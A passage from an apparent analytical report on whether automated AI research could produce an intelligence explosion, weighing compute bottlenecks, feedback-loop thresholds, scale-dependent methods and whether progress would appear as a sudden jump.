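Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. With unlimited expert labour, a company could design better experiments, stop failures early and optimise every part of its software. He thinks this would speed up progress at least tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold, so he places ρ between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the bottleneck has little effect at first and becomes severe after several orders of magnitude. He estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

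### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). A value above 1 means researchers can readily replace computing, while below 1 computing can limit their progress.

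The two estimates support opposite conclusions. Using raw computing as the measure gives an elasticity of 2.58, which implies no hard bottleneck. Counting experiments close in size to the largest training run instead gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra research effort adds nothing without extra experiments.

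The companies' spending shifted from staff towards computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, so the companies may have been replacing staff with computing. But near-frontier experiments grew so much that the price of each one rose faster than salaries, so the companies may instead have been paying more for experiments they couldn't do without.

The data are too limited to decide between the two readings. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. In the frontier version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

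### Is the loop already strong enough?

A calculation from September 2026 suggests that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, follow one improvement around the loop. Better software raises a model's ability, the abler model adds to research effort, and the extra effort improves the software again. Progress accelerates without outside help if

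returns to research × gain in research effort per point of ability × points of ability per unit of efficiency > 1

They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the returns to 1. Past models suggest that ability rises by 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of effective compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The gain in research effort therefore has to exceed

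1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.15

or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported working four times as fast, which is about 9% per point when spread over 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, a doubling of software efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, but research effort would have to double for the next doubling of efficiency to come as quickly.

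Even 9% per point is probably too high an average. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and speeding up engineering by a given factor raises total research output by less than that factor. But they expect the gain per point to rise as AI takes on more of the research. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An average over 16 points also would not show a recent increase. If all of the fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

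The threshold is uncertain too. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the returns to research are 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The 9% estimate would then exceed it. If added AI labour has made research effort grow more than threefold a year, the threshold rises.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe temporary "growth spurts". AI may quickly improve software that a computer can test, such as kernels, while making little progress on designing new architectures. Kernels can't exceed a chip's peak speed, so these gains would soon run out. In METR's tests on speeding up NanoGPT training, AI agents found improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run.

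### Methods that work only at large scale

Fixed hardware would weaken the feedback loop if past software progress depended on growing training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found this dependence for the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Using an earlier version of their results, Forethought calculates that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7.

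That roughly halves the growth rate, and so halves any r calculated from it. Epoch AI's Ho thinks models of an intelligence explosion have overlooked this problem, which is one reason he leans against an explosion. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%. But Davidson and Houlden had already lowered r from 3 to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger hardware, so halving their final estimate of 1.2 as well would count much the same effect twice.

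But Forethought also gives a reason r could be higher than the historical record suggests. Each increase in computing may open up methods that were useless or impossible to detect before. If companies reach training runs of 10³² FLOP before AI takes over the research, the AI researchers could find many improvements that don't exist at 10²⁷ FLOP. Past progress would then be a poor guide to how much remained to be found.

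Fixed hardware would also change what researchers look for. AI companies have mostly sought methods for ever larger runs because they expected to have more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed supply would focus on getting more from small runs, as university groups do now. Improvements in data might also continue, if they depend less on scale.

### A fast acceleration or a jump?

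The feedback models mostly produce continuous growth, even when it is very fast. In Forethought's main simulation, only the pace of progress changes suddenly, when the company puts its automated researchers to work, and software efficiency grows from its existing level. Without the speed-up, the model assumes that software doubles every three months, counting gains in ability as extra copies. With the median eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days.

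Whether this looks like a jump depends on how often people see the results. Under AI Impacts' rule, three years of progress in one year is a two-year jump if the only measurements come at the beginning and end. If progress is steady, an employee who tests the software every month sees three months of progress each time, two more than the old trend predicts. A company that keeps its models secret for a year could therefore show the public a jump that nobody inside the company saw. Ten years of progress in one year, measured only at the beginning and end, would be a nine-year jump, just short of AI Impacts' "moderate" class.

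A compute bottleneck with ρ = −0.4 would make even three years of progress in one year unlikely. Software progress could be at most 5.7 times as fast as before, which equals 2.8 years of overall progress per year if new hardware contributes nothing. The pace would rise and then level off. With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling would be high enough to allow ten years of progress in one year, so other limits would matter more.

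The calculations by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues concern whether growth speeds up or slows down, not whether it comes in steps. With returns near 1, progress after automation would be close to steady exponential growth. Progress could look more abrupt for a time, particularly if AI quickly removed an inefficiency that had held back the best models, but this spurt would end when another part of the process became the limit.

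Strong scale-dependence could produce a jump when new hardware arrives. In an extreme example, Cunningham and colleagues write ability as

T × min(A, T)

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips. Suppose AI researchers have meanwhile raised A to at least ten times T. A cluster ten times larger would then raise ability on this measure 100-fold, instead of tenfold. Software research would have prepared the jump, but the chips would set its date.

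These models treat progress as a smooth flow of improvements, so they don't cover a single discovery on the scale of the Transformer. Forethought considers a major change of method the more likely way to get 30 years of progress in one year. Without such a change, 30 years of progress at recent rates would require efficiency gains of 30 orders of magnitude, nearly twice as many as in Forethought's highest estimate of what is possible.
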